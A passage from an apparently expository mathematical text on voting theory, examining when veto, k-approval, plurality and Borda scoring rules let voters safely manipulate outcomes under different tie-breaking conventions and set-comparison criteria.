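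The veto rule is a poor way to elect a winner because voters cannot show which alternative they like best. Kondratev and Nesterov list unanimity among the properties that all the rules they study satisfy. The veto rule satisfies it only in the weak sense that a unanimous favourite is always among the leaders. Their theorem implies that other alternatives can tie with it.

A few voters can also override almost everyone else when no tie-break is needed. Suppose that 98 of 100 voters rank four alternatives in the order a, b, c, d. Of the other two voters, one ranks a last and one ranks b last. Then d has 98 vetoes, a and b have one each, and c has none, so c wins outright although 98% of the voters rank it third.

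If a comes first in the tie-breaking order, any one of the 98 could have elected a by vetoing c, which would have left a, b and c with one veto each. But a voter who knows only that c won cannot rule out that d was close behind, so none of the 98 regrets voting honestly. Voters regret honesty in this sense only if they could have known that a particular lie was better, so a voter without regret may still be unhappy with the result.

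A group also loses its blocking power when it dislikes two alternatives equally. Kondratev and Nesterov show that with four alternatives, no group smaller than the whole electorate can guarantee that its bottom two both lose. This gives candidates or parties that most voters dislike a chance to win.

Suppose 60 voters prefer a to x and 40 prefer x to a, so a wins a contest between the two. The supporters of x then nominate a second, very similar candidate, y. These 40 voters still veto a. If half of the other 60 veto x and half veto y, x and y get 30 vetoes each and one of them wins, although 60% of voters rank a first. Plurality creates the opposite incentive. According to Kondratev and Nesterov, a party needs the support of two-thirds of the voters before it can safely nominate two candidates under plurality.

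We can also judge the veto rule by the axioms that lead to it. Endriss and Fioravanti list three sets of axioms, each of which singles out the veto rule when ties are left unbroken. All three sets require equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of alternatives, and reinforcement, which means that if two separate electorates have some winners in common, the combined electorate must elect exactly those winners. The remaining axioms in each set distinguish the veto rule from other rules that meet these shared requirements.

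Kurihara's 2018 version adds the conditions that the outcome may depend only on last places and that a sole voter must never get her last choice. Among scoring rules, only the veto rule meets both, because the first requires all places above the last to earn the same score and the second requires the last place to earn less. Baharad and Nitzan's 2005 version instead includes the principle that every minority group should have some veto power, and the condition that a large enough majority can outweigh a small group except in breaking ties.

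Barberà and Dutta's 1982 version is the closest to the question of regret. One of its conditions is that the outcome must not change when a voter reorders losing alternatives that she ranks above the winner. Under plurality and Borda, this reordering is exactly the lie that cannot leave her worse off. Under the veto rule, it has no effect on the outcome.

People who accept these axioms have a reason to use the veto rule, but some of its properties look good or bad depending on the example. Endriss and Fioravanti define one called B-congruity, which requires that if x is among the winners, it stays among them when new voters arrive who do not rank x last. The veto rule satisfies this because the newcomers add no vetoes against x. The requirement seems reasonable if the newcomers rank x second, but less so if they rank it second to last, since x must stay among the winners no matter how many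 of them there are.

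## Rules between veto and plurality: how many positions fall short of the top score

The scoring rules between veto and plurality give first and second place the same score and give a lower score to at least the last two places, so $1 < k^* < m-1$. Such rules need at least four alternatives. The simplest are the $k$-approval rules with $k$ from 2 to $m-2$, under which each voter in effect rejects $m-k$ alternatives.

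Reijngoud and Endriss proved two theorems about voters who know only the winner, but neither covers this middle range. Adding voters never makes plurality regret-free and never makes the veto rule fail, but in this range adding a single voter can make a regret-free rule fail.

We say that a voter marks down an alternative when she ranks it in one of the bottom $k^*$ places. Together, $n$ voters can mark down at most $k^*n$ different alternatives, and much depends on whether this number reaches $m$.

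### When some alternative always keeps full marks

If $k^*n < m$, at least one alternative gets the top score on every ballot, and only such an alternative can win. With fixed-order tie-breaking, the winner is the first alternative in the order that nobody marks down, regardless of how far the lower scores fall below the top score. For example, with three voters and seven alternatives, 5-approval always elects the same winner as the scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 0.

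Arribillaga and colleagues proved that, with more than two voters, a fixed-order rule of this kind is regret-free if and only if $k^*n = m-1$.

To see why the rule passes at that value, suppose w wins when a voter casts an honest ballot. She cannot have marked w down, so she gave the top score to w and to every alternative she prefers to w. She cannot give the alternatives she prefers any more points, so lying can help her only if she marks w down. But she has only $k^*$ low places, so if she uses one on w, she must give the top score to at least one of her $k^*$ least preferred alternatives.

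The other voters have $k^*(n-1) = m-1-k^*$ low places between them, exactly the number of alternatives that remain after excluding w and her bottom $k^*$. So the others may have marked down each remaining alternative once. In that case w won as the only alternative with full marks, and after the lie only the alternatives she has just promoted have full marks. She likes all of them less than w, so the lie would have hurt her.

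Now suppose $k^*n \le m-2$. At least two alternatives always keep full marks, so the last alternative in the tie-breaking order, z, can never win. Let a come first in the order, and consider a voter who ranks z last and a just above her bottom $k^*$. When a wins, she regrets not having swapped a and z. The swap rules out a, z still cannot win, and she still marks down the rest of her bottom $k^*$, so the new winner must be an alternative she prefers to a.

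The same lie works against the veto rule when there are too few voters, and in both cases it helps in every profile consistent with the winner.

With three voters and $k^* = 2$, the rule passes with seven alternatives and fails with eight. Suppose there are seven, and one voter ranks a fifth, y sixth and z seventh. She sees a win, which happens whenever neither of the other two voters marks it down. Each of them then has 15 possible pairs of alternatives to mark down, which makes 225 combinations. If she had swapped a and z, one of her four favourites would have won in 219 of these. In the remaining six, the other two voters mark down all four favourites between them, and z would have won. The rule passes because of these six. With eight alternatives, she has five favourites above a and the other two voters can mark down only four of them, so the swap cannot elect z.

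A rule that passes in this way also guarantees each voter that none of her $k^*$ least preferred alternatives can win, however the others vote. With seven alternatives and three voters, this rules out each voter's bottom two but no more. If all three voters have the same ranking and their fifth choice comes first in the tie-breaking order, their fifth choice wins.

### When the voters can mark down every alternative

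When $k^*n \ge m$, there may be no alternative that gets the top score from every voter, so the lower scores can affect the result. Arribillaga and colleagues proved that, in this case, a rule in the middle range is not regret-free if the two highest of its $k^*$ lower scores are equal ($s_{m-k^*+1} = s_{m-k^*+2}$).

The lie behind this result is the same safe swap that works against plurality and Borda, but further down the ballot. Here the first two places earn the same score, so swapping a voter's first and second choices does nothing. She must instead swap the last alternative that gets the top score with the one just below it, and this is safe only if she ranks the winner below both.

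A profile in which this works is easy to build:

- One voter puts y in the highest of her low places and w in the next one, so both get the same score from her.
- Every other voter gives both y and w the top score.
- Between them, the voters use their remaining $k^*n - 2$ low places to mark down each of the other $m-2$ alternatives at least once.

The last step is possible exactly because $k^*n \ge m$. Each of the other voters also has enough alternatives to fill her low places without using y or w, because $k^* \le m-2$.

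Now y and w each fall short of a perfect total by the difference between the top score and the next score down, and every other alternative falls short by at least as much. If w comes first in the tie-breaking order, w wins. The first voter, who prefers y to w, can make y the sole winner by swapping it with the alternative just above it, which gives y the top score on every ballot. The swap doesn't change w's score, because w is below both alternatives on her ballot. The profile is also manipulable under voter tie-breaking if the designated voter is one of the other voters and ranks w first.

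For example, four voters choose among seven alternatives under 5-approval, and ties go to a. The first voter ranks g fifth, b sixth and a seventh.

| Voter | Crosses out honestly | Crosses out after the first voter's lie |
|---|---|---|
| First | a, b | a, g |
| Second | c, d | c, d |
| Third | e, f | e, f |
| Fourth | c, g | c, g |

With honest votes, c has two points and the other six alternatives have three each, so a wins the tie. After the lie, b has four points and wins. The first voter ranks a last, so lying could not have given her a worse result. 5-approval of the same seven alternatives is regret-free with three voters, but not with four.

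Both theorems apply to the $k$-approval rules, because all their lower places earn the same. With fixed-order tie-breaking, more than two voters and $k$ between 2 and $m-2$, Arribillaga and colleagues obtain a simple corollary. The rule is regret-free if and only if

$$(m-k)\,n = m-1.$$

| Voters | Alternatives | Rule | $k^*n$ | Regret-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4-approval | 6 | No, because voters can mark down every alternative |
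| 3 | 7 | 5-approval | 6 | Yes, because exactly one alternative can be left over |
| 3 | 8 | 6-approval | 6 | No, because at least two are always left over |
| 4 | 7 | 5-approval | 8 | No, because voters can mark down every alternative |

The equation has exactly one solution if $n$ divides $m-1$, and none otherwise. Three voters can use 5-approval for seven alternatives, 7-approval for ten and 9-approval for thirteen. In each case, every voter rejects $(m-1)/n$ alternatives.

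For the committee of five with 40 applicants, no $k$-approval rule passes, since 39 is not a multiple of five. With 41 applicants, the rule in which each member crosses out eight names would pass. If one member fell ill, the other four could cross out at most 32 names, and the rule would fail because too many applicants would be left. If a sixth member joined, the committee could cross out all 41, and the rule would fail because there might be no applicants left. To keep the property, a committee would have to set the number of names each member crosses out after it knew how many members would vote and how many applicants there were.

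### An exception that an earlier theorem missed

The corollary contradicts a theorem that Endriss and colleagues stated in 2016: every $k$-approval rule with $k \le m-2$ gives some voter a safe manipulation when she knows only the winner. They used the same fixed-order tie-breaking as the corollary and put no condition on the number of voters, so 5-approval with seven alternatives and three voters is a counterexample.

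The error is in the first step of the proof, where a voter who ranks the winner below place $k+1$ swaps the alternatives in places $k$ and $k+1$ (the safe swap described above). A footnote rules out such a voter under the veto rule, where place $k+1$ is the last, but the proof assumes that one exists for smaller $k$.

That assumption can fail even when the ballot has places below $k+1$. In the counterexample, the voter would have to rank the winner seventh. But three voters can cross out at most six of the seven alternatives, so the winner is always one that nobody crosses out, and everyone ranks it fifth or higher.

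The theorem's conclusion is wrong only when $(m-k)n = m-1$, but the 2016 proof also needs changes in the other two cases. When $(m-k)n \ge m$, the profile with y and w contains the voter missing from the proof, and the original swap works. When $(m-k)n \le m-2$, that voter still does not exist, but a different voter can manipulate safely by crossing out the winner instead of an alternative that could never win.

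### Unequal lower scores in larger electorates

The theorem for $k^*n \ge m$ does not apply to rules such as 3, 3, 1, 0, because the two lower scores differ, and Arribillaga and colleagues leave such rules open. An argument that is not in their paper shows that when there are at least as many voters as alternatives, every rule in the middle range fails, whatever its lower scores and whichever of the two conventions breaks ties.

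The idea is to make a voter's last choice win while her second-to-last choice is level with it. Choose two alternatives, y and z, and let the voters rank them as follows:

- The first voter ranks y second to last and z last.
- The second voter ranks z second to last and y last.
- The other $n-2$ voters put y and z in the top two places, and between them they rank each of the other $m-2$ alternatives last at least once and second to last at least once.

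The other voters can do this because $n-2 \ge m-2$. In the middle range, at least two alternatives remain, so no voter has to rank the same one in both places.

First and second place earn the same score, so y and z each have $(n-2)s_1 + s_{m-1} + s_m$ points. Every other alternative also has at least one second-to-last place and one last place, and gets at most $s_1$ points from each of the other $n-2$ ballots, so none of them can have more points than y and z.

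If z comes first in the fixed order, it wins. Under voter tie-breaking, z wins if the designated voter is one of the $n-2$ and ranks it first. In either case the first voter's last choice has won. Had she moved y to the top of her ballot, y would have gained $s_1 - s_{m-1}$ points, which is positive because at least two places earn less than the top score. No other alternative would have gained anything, so y would have won outright. Since she already had her worst possible result, she knows that the lie could not have hurt her.

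With four voters, four alternatives and scores 3, 3, 1, 0, the ballots can be as follows.

| Voter | Honest ballot | After the first voter's lie |
|---|---|---|
| First | u, v, y, z | y, u, v, z |
| Second | u, v, z, y | u, v, z, y |
| Third | y, z, v, u | y, z, v, u |
| Fourth | z, y, u, v | z, y, u, v |

All four alternatives have 7 points after honest votes, and z wins the tie. After the lie, y has 9 points, u and z have 7, and v has 5.

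For fixed-order tie-breaking, this conclusion also follows from a proof in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* that no scoring rule other than veto passes that paper's test when $n \ge m$. For rules with $s_1 = s_2$, the proof uses nearly the same profile and the same lie. In every profile the proof uses, the manipulating voter's last choice wins and she could have prevented it, so these profiles also show regret.

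The veto rule avoids this manipulation because it already gives second-to-last place the top score, so moving y up doesn't raise y's score. Arribillaga and colleagues proved that rules with $s_1 > s_2$ are not regret-free when there are three or more voters. So when $n \ge m \ge 3$, veto is the only regret-free scoring rule.

A single voter can sometimes manipulate a rule that is almost veto. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and the rule gives 1 point for each of the top eight places, 0.999 for second-to-last place and 0 for last place. This rule nearly always agrees with veto when one alternative has clearly the fewest last places. But with ten or more voters, there is a profile in which a voter's last choice wins and she can make the alternative she ranks just above it win instead, by moving that alternative into her top eight and so adding a thousandth of a point to its total.

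### Fewer voters than alternatives

When $n < m$, the other voters may not have enough last places to keep all of a voter's preferred alternatives from winning, and her last choice may be unable to win. The published theorems do not settle which rules pass when $n < m \le k^*n$ and the two highest lower scores differ. We can work out the smallest cases by hand, and in some of them a rule passes.

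With three voters, four alternatives and the scores 1, 1, $s$, 0, where $\tfrac23 < s < 1$, no voter's last choice can win, and the construction for larger electorates has no counterpart. If a voter ranks $z$ last, $z$ has at most 2 points. The ballots give out $6 + 3s$ points in all, so the other three alternatives share at least $4 + 3s$, and one of them has at least $\tfrac43 + s$, which is more than 2 because $s > \tfrac23$.

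When $s$ is at most $\tfrac23$, a single voter can manipulate the rule. Let z come first in the tie-breaking order, and let the first voter rank the alternatives u, v, y, z. For $s$ above ½, suppose the others vote z, u, y, v and z, v, y, u. Then z, u and v have 2 points each, y has $3s$, and z wins the tie. If the first voter moves y to the top, y gets $1 + 2s$ points, which is more than 2. For $s$ up to ½, suppose the others vote z, y, u, v and z, v, y, u. Again z wins with 2 points, and if the first voter moves y to the top, y gets $2 + s$.

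Above $\tfrac23$, the rule passes. Three third places are then worth more than two full scores and a last place. At least one alternative is ranked last by none of the three voters, so the winner always comes from this group, as under the veto rule, and third places only help to choose within it. Suppose a voter's third choice has won. The only lie that can help her ranks it last, but if the other two voters each ranked a different one of her top two alternatives last, this lie would have elected her last choice. If her second choice has won, a helpful lie must lower it to third or last place, and a similar check shows that each such lie would elect one of her bottom two in some profile.

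With five alternatives, three voters and the scores 1, 1, 1, $s$, 0, the rule is regret-free for every $s$ strictly between 0 and 1. It is not regret-free at $s = 0$, where it is 3-approval, or at $s = 1$, where it is the veto rule with too few voters.

To check this, let a voter rank the alternatives a, b, c, d, e. At least two alternatives have no last places, and they share at most three fourth places. So one of them is fourth at most once and has at least $2 + s$ points. The voter's last choice, e, has at most 2 points, so it cannot win.

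Suppose d has won. She already gives a, b and c the top score, so a helpful lie must rank d last. But the others may have voted b, d, e, c, a and a, d, e, c, b. If she votes honestly, d then wins with $2 + s$ points. If she ranks d last, d has 2 points, e has at least $2 + s$, and nothing else reaches $2 + s$, so e, her last choice, wins.

Suppose c has won. A helpful lie must move c to fourth or last place, and two profiles are enough to show the danger:

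- If the others voted b, c, e, d, a and a, c, e, d, b, then c won with 3 points. Every such lie would have elected e, except the one that ranks c fourth and e last.
- If the others voted c, d, e, b, a and c, d, e, a, b, then c again won with 3 points. The remaining lie would have raised d to 3 and cut c to $2 + s$, so d would have won.

The case where b has won is the same, but with b and c exchanged in the other voters' ballots. If a has won, the voter already has her favourite. No outcome in these profiles depends on a tie-break.

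This explains why a value of $s$ between 0 and 1 can do better than both 3-approval ($s = 0$) and the veto rule ($s = 1$). The veto rule fails here because, as in the earlier example with three voters and five alternatives, the last alternative in the tie-breaking order can never win. With any $s$ below 1, fourth places can break ties between the leaders, so even that alternative can win. Under 3-approval, fourth and fifth place earn the same score, so a voter's last choice can win while tied with her fourth choice. Any $s$ above 0 prevents her last choice from winning.

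With six alternatives, the advantage disappears. Suppose a voter ranks them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the tie-breaking order begins with e and ends with f. If e wins, no alternative has the top score from every voter. The six low places must therefore fall on six different alternatives, and the other two voters' fifth places fall on two of a, b, c and d. Those two tie with e at $2 + s$ points each and lose. If she had swapped e and f, they would have tied with f instead. Since f loses every tie, one of her top four would have won. The same swap works for any $k^*$ when the highest lower score is larger than the next. Together with the published theorem for equal scores, this means that every fixed-order rule in the middle range fails when $k^*n = m$.

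The table brings together the results for three voters, fixed-order tie-breaking and the scores $1, \dots, 1, s, 0$.

| Alternatives | $s = 0$ | $0 < s < 1$ | $s = 1$ (veto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fails | Passes if $s > \tfrac23$ | Passes |
| 5 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 6 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 7 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 8 or more | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Adding a fourth voter ends the success at seven alternatives for every $s$ below 1, not only for 5-approval. Suppose $0 < s < 1$, a voter ranks e sixth and f seventh, and the tie-breaking order again begins with e and ends with f. When e wins, each of the voter's top five is ranked sixth or last on at least one of the other three ballots. At least two of the five are never ranked last there, and they share at most three sixth places, so one of them has exactly one sixth place. That alternative ties with e and loses only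 on the tie-break. If the voter had swapped e and f, one of her top five would have won in every such case.

The cases that remain open have more alternatives than voters but fewer than $k^*n$, and their highest score below the top score is larger than the next one. The example with four alternatives shows that $k^*$, $n$ and $m$ alone cannot settle these cases: with three voters, the scores 1, 1, 0.6, 0 fail and 1, 1, 0.7, 0 pass. The treatment of ties also matters, but mainly when $k^*n \le m-2$, where the failures all rely on an alternative that a fixed tie-breaking order prevents from ever winning.

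## How the treatment of ties changes the answer

With too few voters, the veto rule fails the regret test because everyone knows in advance which alternative loses every tie. A voter who likes that alternative least can stop voting against it without risk. If ties instead go to the tied alternative that a designated voter ranks highest, she cannot be sure this is safe, because she does not know that voter's ranking.

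Arribillaga and colleagues proved that with voter tie-breaking, the veto rule is regret-free for any number of voters and alternatives. Every scoring rule with $k^*n < m$ is also regret-free when there are more than two voters. When a fixed order breaks ties, the veto rule is regret-free only if there are at least $m-1$ voters, and the other rules in this range are regret-free only if $k^*n = m-1$.

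### Three voters and five alternatives again

In the earlier election with three voters and the alternatives a, b, c, d and z, the first voter honestly vetoes z, and a wins. Under the fixed order, she would certainly have got a better winner by vetoing a instead.

Now let the second voter break ties. As far as the first voter knows, the ballots may have been as follows.

| Voter | Ranking | Vetoes |
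|---|---|---|
| First | c, d, b, a, z | z |
| Second (breaks ties) | z, a, d, c, b | b |
| Third | a, z, d, b, c | c |

Only a and d receive no veto, and the second voter prefers a. If the first voter lied and vetoed a, only d and z would receive no veto, and the second voter would choose z, the first voter's last choice.

The second voter's ranking and the third voter's veto can combine in 600 ways. If the first voter is honest, a wins in 150 of them. If she vetoed a instead, z would win in 60 of those 150, and b, c and d would win in 30 each. Under the fixed order, z won in none of the 16 cases.

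The same argument works for any number of voters and alternatives. Suppose w has won and an ordinary voter, whose last choice is z, considers vetoing w instead of z. No other kind of lie can help her. The designated voter may have ranked z first and w second, and perhaps nobody else vetoed either. Then w won only because the ordinary voter vetoed z, and her lie would have elected z.

The July 2023 version of the proof by Arribillaga and colleagues assumes that the designated voter can never gain by lying. A proof has to treat her separately, because sometimes she can. Suppose there are three voters and she ranks the alternatives y, w, z, while one of the others vetoes y and the other vetoes z. If she votes honestly, she vetoes z, and w wins as the only alternative without a veto. If she submits y, z, w instead, each alternative has one veto and her false ranking breaks the tie in favour of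 y.

The theorem still holds, because she cannot know that this lie is safe. If both of the others had vetoed y, the same false ballot would have elected z. In general, if w wins and she prefers some other alternatives to it, the other voters must have vetoed each of those at least once, and they may have vetoed nothing else. Then, if she vetoed w, the only alternatives without a veto would be ones she likes less than w.

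### Rules with more than one low place

When $k^*n < m$, the designated voter chooses among the alternatives that get the top score from everyone. She cannot gain by lying, because she already gives the top score to every alternative she prefers to the winner.

As under a fixed order, a voter other than the designated one can gain only by marking down the winner, w, which means giving the top score to some alternative x from her bottom $k^*$. But the designated voter may have ranked x first and w second, and all the remaining voters may have given both the top score. In that case w won because the would-be manipulator marked down x, and her lie would have elected x, which she ranks below w.

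The argument does not depend on how many other alternatives keep full marks, which is why the exact equation $k^*n = m-1$ no longer matters. For example, three voters can use 6-approval for eight alternatives, which fails under a fixed order. But the convention cannot rescue a $k$-approval rule in the middle range once $k^*n \ge m$, since the manipulation described earlier works under both. With more than two voters, such a rule is therefore regret-free under voter tie-breaking if and only if

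$$(m-k)\,n < m.$$

This is a much easier condition to meet. With a fixed order, the committee of five with forty applicants could not use any $k$-approval rule. If the chair breaks ties, each member can cross out any number of names from one to seven. The rule also works if an ordinary member is absent, since four members crossing out seven names each still leave at least 12. But if a sixth member joined, the six could cross out all forty names. A committee that expects new members could let everyone cross out six names instead.

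### The designated voter's advantage

Voter tie-breaking makes every scoring rule efficient, so the veto rule can pass the regret test without rejecting unanimous favourites. But this way of breaking ties treats voters unequally, and in small electorates the inequality can be severe.

If the committee uses the veto rule, the other four members can block at most four applicants, so the chair always gets one of her top five. If the other members vetoed at random, her favourite would win about 90% of the time. Each of them can be sure of blocking only one applicant.

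Crossing out more names weakens the chair. If every member crosses out seven, the other four can together block 28 applicants, so the chair can guarantee only that one of her top 29 wins. Her favourite would now win about 46% of the time if the others crossed out names at random. Every member can guarantee keeping out seven applicants.

In a large electorate with few alternatives, ties are rare, so the designated voter seldom has one to break. The veto rule already passes there under a fixed order. It fails under a fixed order but passes under voter tie-breaking only when $n \le m-2$. In that case at least two alternatives share the lead in every election, so the designated voter always has a tie to break.

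With two voters and three alternatives, every regret-free rule treats either the voters or the alternatives unequally. Arribillaga and colleagues proved that the only regret-free rules that treat all alternatives alike in this case are dictatorships and the veto rule with voter tie-breaking, and none of these treats both voters alike. Without the regret-free requirement, a rule can treat both voters alike and all alternatives alike, by Moulin's condition, because 3 is not a sum of 2s.

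The protection also depends on the designated voter keeping her ranking private. In the election with five alternatives, suppose the first voter knew that the second voter ranked a first and z last. The second voter's veto would already prevent z from winning, so the first voter could safely move her own veto to a.

An outside chair who casts no ordinary ballot would offer the same protection without favouring any of the voters. The published theorem does not cover this case, but the same reasoning applies. A voter who does not know the chair's ranking cannot rule out that she ranks z first and w second. The chair also has no reason to lie, since she picks her favourite among the leaders.

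Real institutions settle ties using something other than the ballots. In *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, Brandt and Lederer (2021) mention the American Vice President's tie-breaking vote in the Senate and the lotteries that sometimes decide tied state elections. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and Brill note that choosing a single winner is a reasonable practical requirement. This requirement conflicts with equal treatment when the winner must be chosen using only the ballots.

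### Comparing sets of winners

If the final choice happens outside the voting rule, the outcome can be the whole set of leaders, and voters must then compare sets.

Kelly's comparison requires every member of the better set to be at least as good as every member of the other. Two sets that share two or more members are never comparable, because each contains something worse than a member of the other.

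Fishburn's comparison lets the voter compare more sets. Under it, a set B is better than a set C if they differ and two conditions hold:

- everything in B but not in C is better than everything in C;
- everything in B is better than everything in C but not in B.

The table applies both comparisons to a voter who ranks a first, b second and c third.

| Sets | Kelly | Fishburn |
|---|---|---|
| {a} and {b, c} | {a} is better | {a} is better |
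| {a, b} and {b, c} | {a, b} is better | {a, b} is better |
| {a, b} and {a, b, c} | Not comparable | {a, b} is better |
| {a, b} and {a, c} | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| {a, c} and {b} | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The third row shows where they disagree. Brandt and Brill interpret Fishburn's comparison as one made by a voter who expects someone with a fixed but unknown ranking to break the tie. A tie-breaker who would pick a or b from {a, b, c} would make the same choice from {a, b}. Removing c therefore changes the result only if the tie-breaker would have picked c, and the voter can only gain from the change.

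Kelly's comparison suits a voter who knows nothing about how the final choice will be made. For all she knows, the procedure might pick a from the larger set and b from the smaller one.

Berzi and colleagues use Kelly's comparison to extend the regret test to sets. The voter knows which alternatives tied for first place when she voted honestly. As before, a lie counts against the rule only if it sometimes helps and never hurts, but now it must also never lead to a set that she cannot compare with the honest outcome. A rule can therefore pass only because the voter cannot compare two sets.

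### Borda and plurality without a tie-break

Most of the negative results come from two properties. Both concern what happens when a profile has a single winner w, and a voter who ranks x immediately above y, and both above w, swaps x and y.

- Up-monotonicity requires that after any such swap the winning set is {w}, {y} or {y, w}.
- Up-sensitivity requires that in at least one profile such a swap brings y into the winning set.

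Up-monotonicity makes the lie safe, because she likes each of these sets at least as much as {w}, and up-sensitivity ensures that the lie sometimes helps. Berzi and colleagues proved that any rule with both properties is manipulable by a voter who knows only the winning set.

Every scoring rule is up-monotonic, for the same reason that the swap was safe under a fixed order. We now need only one profile in which the swap helps. For Borda with three voters, suppose one voter ranks the alternatives b, a, c and the other two rank them c, a, b. Then c wins with 4 points to 3 for a and 2 for b. If the first voter moves a to the top, a also has 4 points, and she prefers a tie between a and c to c winning outright.

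The two properties also apply to rules other than scoring rules. In the December revision of *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) also analyse the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by their pairwise majority wins minus their pairwise majority defeats.

Berzi and colleagues proved that, with at least three alternatives and at least four voters, every scoring rule that always elects a unanimous favourite outright ($s_1 > s_2$) can be manipulated by a voter who knows the winning set. For even electorates, the proof uses essentially the same profile as Reijngoud and Endriss. The swap creates a tie between the voter's second and third choices, which she prefers to a win for her third choice, so the manipulation works without a tie-break.

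Plurality with five voters and three alternatives needs a different argument. A sole winner must have at least three first places, and no single voter can bring another alternative level with it. But a voter can also learn something useful from a tie. Brandt and Lederer give an example in which two voters rank the alternatives a, b, c, two rank them c, a, b, and the fifth ranks them b, c, a. Plurality produces a tie between a and c. If the fifth voter puts c first, c wins outright.

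This is presented as a lie by a voter who knows every ballot, but under plurality she only needs to know that a and c are tied for first, because one more vote for c always makes it the sole winner.

With two or three voters, no voter can gain by lying under plurality if she judges winning sets by Kelly's comparison, even if she knows all the ballots. When there are three voters and the other two put the same alternative first, it wins however she votes. If all three put different alternatives first, the winning set includes her favourite, and voting for another alternative would give her a set without it. When a fixed order broke ties, three voters were enough to make plurality manipulable, because the order could turn the three-way tie into a win for her last choice.

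Borda fails with two or more voters, provided there are at least three alternatives. With two voters, burying a rival becomes safe. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives b, a, c and learns that a and b have tied for first place. If she had swapped a and c, b would have won alone. The swap takes one point from a and gives one to c, so c could have caught up with b only if it had been one point behind. Since c is just below a on her ballot, that would require the other voter to have put a and c in the same place, which is impossible. In the earlier Borda example with three voters, the voter knew only that a had won, and burying a could have elected c.

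### The veto rule without a tie-break

Berzi and colleagues proved that with four or more alternatives and $n < m-1$, no voter can gain by lying under the veto rule, as judged by Kelly's comparison, even if they know all the ballots. The fixed-order veto rule fails the regret test in exactly this range.

The winners are the alternatives without a veto, and there are always at least two. Suppose a voter moves her veto from her last choice, z, to another alternative. If nobody else vetoed z, then z joins the winners and the new set is not better. If somebody else did, the lie can remove at most one winner. At least two of the old winners remain, so Kelly's comparison cannot rank the new set against the old one.

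This resistance arises largely because the rule leaves many alternatives tied. In the committee of five, at least 35 of the forty applicants always tie for first place. Somebody still has to choose among them, and the members may care a great deal about who does.

If $n \ge m-1$ and there are at least four alternatives, a fully informed voter can sometimes gain. For example, if two alternatives have no veto and her last choice has at least two, she can move her veto to the less attractive of the leaders and leave the other as the sole winner. But a voter who knows only the winning set never has a safe lie, for one of three reasons:

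- If z, her last choice, is among the winners, any lie that changes the result makes z the sole winner.
- If z and at least one other alternative have lost, she may have cast the only veto against z while the others vetoed only the remaining losers. Moving her veto would then add z to the winners.
- If z is the only loser, perhaps everybody vetoed it. Moving her veto would then remove one winner and leave at least two, and she cannot compare this set with the old one.

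The last reason fails with three alternatives, because only one winner remains. Suppose the voter ranks them a, b, z and learns that a and b have tied. If she could be sure that z was far enough behind, she could veto b and make a the sole winner.

She can be sure that the lie works if 3 does not divide $n-1$. Suppose a and b have $L$ vetoes each and z has the remaining $n - 2L$, which is more than $L$. If z had only one veto more than each of the others, then $n$ would be $3L + 1$, and 3 would divide $n-1$. So z has at least two more, and moving one veto from z to b leaves a alone with the fewest.

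If 3 divides $n-1$, the gap may be a single veto. The same lie would then tie z with a and put b behind them, changing the winning set from {a, b} to {a, z}. With three alternatives, the veto rule therefore passes with 4, 7 or 10 voters but fails with 5, 6, 8 or 9. It passes with any of these numbers under either way of choosing a single winner.

### Fishburn's comparison and the divisibility condition

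The positive result for four or more alternatives depends on the voter being unable to compare a set with a smaller set inside it. Under Fishburn's comparison, she can compare the two when the smaller set leaves out only the alternatives she likes least. Berzi and colleagues proved that under this comparison, with at least three alternatives, a single voter can manipulate the veto rule whenever $m$ does not divide $n-1$.

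Suppose all the alternatives except z, a voter's last choice, tie for first with $L$ vetoes each. Then z has $n - (m-1)L$ vetoes. If this equals $L + 1$, then $n = mL + 1$, so $m$ divides $n-1$. Otherwise z has at least $L + 2$ vetoes, and the voter can move her veto from z to y, her second-to-last choice. This removes y from the winners without adding z. She prefers the new set because it leaves out only y, her least favorite of the old winners.

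With five voters and five alternatives, for example, a four-way tie for first place means that all five voters vetoed z, because five vetoes are too few to produce that tie in any other way. Each voter then knows that her veto was unnecessary and that she could have used it to remove her second-to-last choice.

With six voters she could not be sure. All six might have vetoed z, or z might have had two vetoes and every other alternative one. In the second case, moving her veto from z to y would have replaced y with z in the winning set.

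The rule passes whenever $m$ divides $n-1$. The other voters may then have spread their vetoes equally over all the alternatives, in which case only her veto kept z from tying for first place. The arguments for the other winning sets do not rely on sets being incomparable under Kelly's comparison, so they also work under Fishburn's.

The table compares the conventions for the veto rule when voters know only the winner or, if ties remain unbroken, the winning set.

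| Alternatives | Voters | Fixed order | Designated voter | Sets, Kelly | Sets, Fishburn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 5 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | 3 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 5 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 6 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The rule can fail under Fishburn's comparison, which fits a tie-breaker with an unknown ranking, even though such a tie-breaker protects it in single-winner elections. The results differ because a voter who learns only the name of one winner cannot tell how many vetoes her last choice received. If she learns that all the other alternatives tied, she can sometimes infer that her last choice was at least two vetoes behind. A committee with an outside chair could avoid this problem by announcing only the chair's final choice, not the tie.

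An exact tie among all alternatives but one is extremely unlikely in a large electorate, but it happens in a small committee whenever everyone agrees on the worst alternative.

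## What changes when the voter knows more or less than the winner

The regret test assumes that a voter has learned only who won. Many voters know less because they vote before anyone announces a result, while others know more because they have seen polls or talked to colleagues. Three other tests make different assumptions about what the voter knows, and the choice of test changes which scoring rules look safe. Borda passes one of these tests with only three voters. Under another, plurality resists manipulation better than the veto rule.

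### When honesty leads to the worst result

In *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, the economist Kazumasa Ikeda considers a voter who expects the worst. Her honest ballot can lead to different winners, depending on how the others vote, and the worst case is the one of these possible winners she likes least. A rule is worst-case strategy-proof if, whenever voting honestly would elect that alternative, no dishonest ballot would elect one she prefers.

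Write $x \succeq_i y$ when voter $i$ likes $x$ at least as much as $y$. Suppose that the others' ballots $P_{-i}$ are a worst case for her honest ranking $P_i$, so that

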